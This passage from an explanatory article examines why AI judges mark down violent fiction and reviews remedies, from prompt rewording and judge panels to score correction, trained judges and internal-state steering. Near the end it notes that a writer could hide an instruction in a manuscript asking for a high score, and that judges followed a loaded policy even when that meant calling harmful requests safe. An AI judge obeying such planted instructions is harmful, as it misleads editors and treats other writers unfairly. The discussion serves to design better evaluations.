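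To allow for this, the evaluator can also measure the effect of an obvious flaw, such as a missing ending. For example, the flaw might lower the score by 0.2 points at one stage and 1.0 at the next, while violence lowers it by 0.1 and then 0.5. Violence has half the effect of the flaw both times, so the model has probably become more responsive to differences in general. If a version can't follow a rating prompt, the evaluator can calculate the average mark from the model's probabilities for the marks 1 to 5.

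A public training stage usually combines safety examples with many others. A researcher could isolate the effect of the safety examples with the two-copy comparison described earlier, training one copy on safety examples and the other on an equal number of ordinary ones. The copies may still differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured this kind of variation by fine-tuning models three times with different random seeds. A researcher could likewise train three copies of each kind. If the safety-trained copies had penalties of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the ordinary ones had 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the safety examples would be the likely cause of the difference.

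## How to reduce the bias

The remedies range from rewording a prompt, which takes almost no effort, to changing the calculations inside a model. Researchers have mostly tested them on other biases, such as a preference for long answers, so nobody knows how well they work against a content penalty in ratings of fiction. An evaluator who tries one should measure the penalty before and after, using the same matched pairs.

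### Reword the prompt

Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT how enjoyable it found a story, without naming any readers. An evaluator for a crime-fiction site could instead ask, "How much would adults who regularly read crime novels enjoy this story, from 1 to 5?" The model would then be predicting particular people's enjoyment, so any distaste it learned in safety fine-tuning should affect the rating less. The models in Yu and colleagues' study of challenged books did adjust their warnings to the reader, but models may not adjust ratings in the same way.

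Telling the judge to ignore violence is riskier. In the invented example from the last section, readers took 0.2 points off the violent versions of the stories, so a judge that ignored violence completely would rate those versions 0.2 points too high. The instruction suits a rubric under which violence shouldn't affect the score, such as one for grammar.

An evaluator can also ask the judge to rate craft and suitability in separate requests. The judge can then mark a story down for gore in the suitability score instead of the craft score. *Curse of Knowledge* reported that scoring each criterion independently can reduce the overlap between criteria. But the judge still processes the violent words when it rates craft, so separate requests won't help much if the words themselves trigger the low mark.

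Another easy change is to replace the labels "appropriate" and "inappropriate" with the neutral labels "Category 1" and "Category 2", and to define each category. In Alloula and colleagues' relabelling experiment, this usually made judges more accurate under a new policy, but in one case it reduced their accuracy to chance.

With the original labels, those judges changed far fewer verdicts than the new policies required. Similarly, a fiction judge could mention crime readers in its explanation without changing its score.

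A longer prompt isn't a reliable solution either. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 ordinary answers and another on 50 answers with features such as irrelevant citations, then had GPT-4o rate both copies' new answers from 1 to 10. With a one-line prompt, the second copy scored about 0.4 points lower on each of three sets of questions. With a detailed rubric, one gap narrowed to 0.2 points and the other two widened to 0.8 and 1.2. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell which gaps were the right size. The paper concludes that judges' penalties for such features stay about the same whatever the prompt, but its published scores don't clearly show this.

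### Prompts and scales in ratings of toxicity

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared 120 judge designs, made by combining ten recent models with three prompts and four rating scales. In one task, each design rated the toxicity of 521 short sentences written by the chat model Grok 4.1. Fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic).

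The short prompt gave only the task and the scale. The medium prompt added more detailed instructions and three examples. The long prompt explained the points on the scale, set out principles and a step-by-step procedure, and gave more examples.

In the table, bias is the difference between a judge's average rating and the average human rating, and error is the typical difference for a single sentence. All figures are in points on the 1–7 scale and are averages of absolute values across the judge designs.

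| Prompt | Bias, all scales | Bias without the −3 to 3 scale | Error per sentence, all scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Long | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The long prompt brought the ratings closer to people's, but much of the drop in bias came from ratings on one badly chosen scale. Judges that rated from −3 to 3 overstated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated 0 as "neutral". When the researchers converted the ratings to the 1–7 scale, a 0 became a 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points.

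The examples may explain some of the remaining improvement. They came from the same collection of sentences, and their scores reflected human ratings, so the longer prompts explained the task better and also showed the judge how people rate. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Someone evaluating fiction could try putting a few violent stories in the prompt, along with the scores readers gave them.

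Long prompts can also make a judge stricter. In another task, models marked answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. Their accuracy was 96.6% with the short prompt and 96.0% with the long one, but the share of their mistakes in which they accepted a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%. A longer rubric for fiction could lower the marks of all stories, so the evaluator should also check the marks of mild ones.

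The toxicity results are only indirect evidence about a content penalty, because a judge could rate an insult's toxicity exactly as people do and still mark a story down too much for containing it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also left out the most toxic sentences to protect their human raters, so their results don't show how well the models agree with people about extreme text.

Still, an average bias of 0.16 points is small on a scale that spans six points. Current models seem to rate moderately rude sentences about as offensive as people do. If they mark down rude fiction too much, it is more likely because they give offensiveness too much weight than because they overestimate it.

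### Average several judges

Averaging the ratings of several model judges doesn't remove a content penalty they all share. Suppose readers would rate a violent story 4.0, and three judges each take off 0.8 points for the violence. The first judge also rates half a point higher than the second, and the third rates half a point lower, so their ratings are 3.7, 3.2 and 2.7. Averaging cancels the differences between the judges, but the result is 3.2, which is still 0.8 points too low. The median is also 3.2, and adding more judges with the same penalty wouldn't help.

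In the toxicity task, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the bias by about 35% compared with a single judge when their prompts and scales could also differ, but by only 19% when all three used the same prompt and scale. If the judges' biases were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, averaging three should reduce the typical bias by about 42% (1 − 1/√3). The reduction would be smaller if the judges shared part of their bias, as they did on the −3 to 3 scale. Adding the second judge reduced the bias the most, and adding judges beyond the third helped little.

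Different companies' models may well share a content penalty, since they have all had safety training. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, five of the six judges usually switched away from the better answer when its tone became sad, angry or fearful, so a majority vote among those five would probably have switched in most pairs too.

A panel can do worse than its best member. If one judge has no content penalty and two have a penalty of 0.9 points, the panel's average penalty is 0.6 points. The evaluator should therefore measure each judge's penalty before choosing the panel, using the prompt and scale planned for the real ratings. Rankings of judges don't carry over well from one combination of prompt and scale to another. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed with people best of the ten models in four of the twelve combinations, but came ninth in two others.

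The evaluator should also keep the individual scores. A story that gets a 2 from one judge and a 4 from another is a good one to give to a human reader.

### Correct the scores afterwards

An evaluator who has measured the penalty can add it back:

corrected score = judge's score + h + p × V.

Here h is the judge's general harshness, p is its content penalty, and V is 1 for a violent story and 0 otherwise. In the last section's example, h was 0.3 and p was 0.7. The correction raises the mild versions' average from 3.6 to 3.9 and the violent versions' from 2.7 to 3.7, matching the readers' averages.

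Adding points back to violent stories requires labelling them first. With a yes-or-no label, a story with one punch gains the same 0.7 points as a story with a massacre, so a graded label would be better. A language model could do the labelling, but if it labels too many stories as violent, some will gain points they didn't lose.

The evaluator can also calibrate the judge on a sample. For example, readers rate 200 of 5,000 manuscripts, and the evaluator fits a formula that predicts their ratings from the judge's score and the violence label, then applies it to the other 4,800. Calibration can also correct a judge that bunches its scores too closely together. But if only 20 of the 200 manuscripts are violent, and the gaps between the readers' and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the correction for violence could easily be wrong by nearly half a point.

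No formula of this kind can recover a distinction the judge didn't make. If the judge gives 1 to both a brilliant violent story and a dreadful one, the formula above raises both to 2.0. The average for violent stories may then be right, but an editor still can't use the scores to choose between the two.

A correction can also fail when the genre changes, even if the judge treats violence the same way in every genre. The figures in this table are invented. A negative deduction means readers prefer the violent version.

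| Genre | Judge's deduction for violence | Readers' deduction | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Horror | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Family saga | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

A correction based on crime fiction would leave violent horror stories rated 0.3 points too low and put violent family sagas 0.7 points too high. In practice, the judge's deduction would probably also vary by genre.

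A correction estimated for one model could also make another model's scores worse. If an update reduces the penalty from 0.7 points to 0.1, the old correction makes violent stories score 0.6 points too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each model had its own tendency to rate too high or too low, and that changing only the model shifted the average toxicity rating by up to 0.53 points.

The evaluator should re-estimate the correction after any change to the model, prompt or scale. This takes less work than the first measurement because the readers' ratings of the matched pairs remain valid, and only the judge has to rate the pairs again.

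### Train a judge on readers' choices

A developer can train a judge on pairs of stories to pick the one readers preferred, instead of correcting a general-purpose judge. The main advantage is that all the training examples concern fiction. In the earlier debt-collector example, the crude reward model marked down a villain's threat because most of its training comparisons were about an assistant threatening its user. If it had been trained only on the comparisons of scenes, it would favour the threat, as the annotators did.

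The judge also learns the tastes of the people whose choices it is trained on. The Reddit users whose votes went into LitBench seemed to like dark humour and may have marked down vivid suffering slightly. A judge trained on their votes might suit a similar forum but would poorly predict what parents want in a bedtime story.

The two stories in a LitBench pair rarely differ in how vividly they depict pain, illness or death. A judge trained on these pairs could therefore become much better at predicting votes overall while learning almost nothing about how graphic violence affects them. If the developer starts from a chat model with safety training, any penalty that model already gives violent text may survive the new training. The developer can reduce this risk by collecting extra pairs in which one story is clearly more violent and having the intended readers choose between them.

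A trained judge may also respond less to instructions. Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4o with JudgeLM, a small open model trained to evaluate answers. Switching from a one-line prompt to a detailed rubric lowered GPT-4o's average scores by 0.21 to 0.98 points, depending on the answers, but moved JudgeLM's by at most 0.22. Gao and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM had learned its criteria in training and so depended less on the prompt. The two models also differ greatly in size, which could explain some of the difference.

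This stability is useful as long as the criteria are right. JudgeLM preferred the copies of Llama trained on answers with biasing features, by 0.06 to 0.29 points, while GPT-4o preferred the copies trained on ordinary answers. If a publisher finds a similar quirk in its own trained judge, it may have to retrain the judge instead of just editing the prompt. It would face the same problem if it wanted to use a judge trained on crime readers' preferences for children's books.

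### Change the model's internal state

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues reported that they could partly reverse several biases in a language model judge while it was processing a text. They studied seven features that can sway a judge, not including profanity or violence: the named source of an answer, its length, its claimed popularity, its citations, its emotional tone, claims about how carefully someone had revised it, and the author's social identity.

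The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions and edited each answer twice for each feature, once to make it look better and once to make it look worse. For popularity, for example, they added a note giving the percentage of earlier reviewers who had rated the answer highly. Seven judges scored the original and edited answers one at a time, from 1 to 10.

Graduate students checked 250 pairs for each feature except the named source. They compared the edited answer with the original on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the two were equally good. Their average ratings for overall quality ranged from 2.94 to 2.99, so on average they found the two almost equally good. But the students saw both versions and could easily disregard an added note, whereas the judges saw only one version. People who saw only one might have been more influenced by the note.

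The unfavourable edits lowered the average score from GPT-4.1 by 0.36 points and those from the other judges by up to 0.94. Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84. Its average fell by 1.56 points when a note said that most reviewers had disliked the answer, and by 0.94 when a note linked the author to a disreputable group, such as extremists.

An unpleasant emotional tone lowered scores by only 0.07 points, although it had changed most of the judges' choices in Ye and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used different rewrites, and its judges compared answers directly instead of scoring them.

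To find the source of a bias inside the model, Xu and colleagues recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They compared the states for original and edited answers in cases where the edit had changed the score by at least 2 points. From the differences, they calculated a typical direction of change, v. They could then alter the state h at one layer while the judge was working:

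h′ = h + αv.

A negative α pushes the state away from the bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removed 52% to 62% of the shift in scores for the three unfavourable edits tested (citations, popularity and revision), while rewriting the text to counteract the same edits removed only 9% to 15%. Using a positive α to push the state of an unedited answer towards the bias lowered its score, and a push of the same size in a random direction had much less effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences the score and isn't just a by-product of the bias.

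Xu and colleagues present this correction as a way to study bias, not as a finished remedy. They tested it on answers that had lost at least 2 points, but an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which answers those were. The corrected scores also didn't fully restore the original order of the answers (rank correlations were 0.67 to 0.83). Since the target was the judge's own score for the unedited answer, the results don't show whether the corrected scores were more accurate by human standards.

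The internal states may be more useful as a warning. A simple formula based on them predicted which edited answers would lose at least a point. On three sets of questions that weren't used to build it, the formula scored 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a language model that saw only the text scored 0.63. An evaluator could use such a formula to decide which texts to send to people.

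Trying the method on violent fiction would require access to the model's internal states, which most commercial judges don't provide. It would also require finding a separate direction for violence, because when Xu and colleagues used the direction for one bias to imitate another, the effect was at most half as large.

The right correction would also be harder to determine. Readers may lower their own ratings for violence, so removing the judge's whole reaction to it could make the judge too lenient. A judge also has to recognize violence to follow the plot of a thriller, and a strong correction might interfere with that.

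### When to keep human raters

Each of these remedies needs human ratings to show whether it worked. People should also keep rating texts directly when nobody yet knows what the intended readers like, for example when a publisher starts a new horror series. If a low score could lose a writer a contract or a prize, a person should read the violent stories that the model places just below the cut-off.

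Human ratings are most needed for the most extreme texts, but raters for these are also the hardest to find. Model judges are attractive partly because they spare people from reading such material, but without human ratings there is nothing to check the judges against. Regular horror readers who know what to expect and can stop at any time may be more suitable raters than a random sample of the public, and they are also closer to the intended audience.

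A judge that is easier to adjust will also follow wrong instructions more readily. If an editor forgets to remove "rate this for children under ten" from the prompt, such a judge will mark down every crime novel on the list. A writer could also hide an instruction in a manuscript asking for a high score. Most judges followed Alloula and colleagues' rule against ball sports even when that meant calling harmful requests safe. A judge that does this would be dangerous in a system that protects children if someone loaded the wrong policy.

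A publisher that needs both flexibility and protection could use two judges. One would predict how much an audience named by the editor would enjoy the text. The other would check whether the text is suitable under a fixed policy that editors can't change in the prompt. Its verdict wouldn't affect the enjoyment score.
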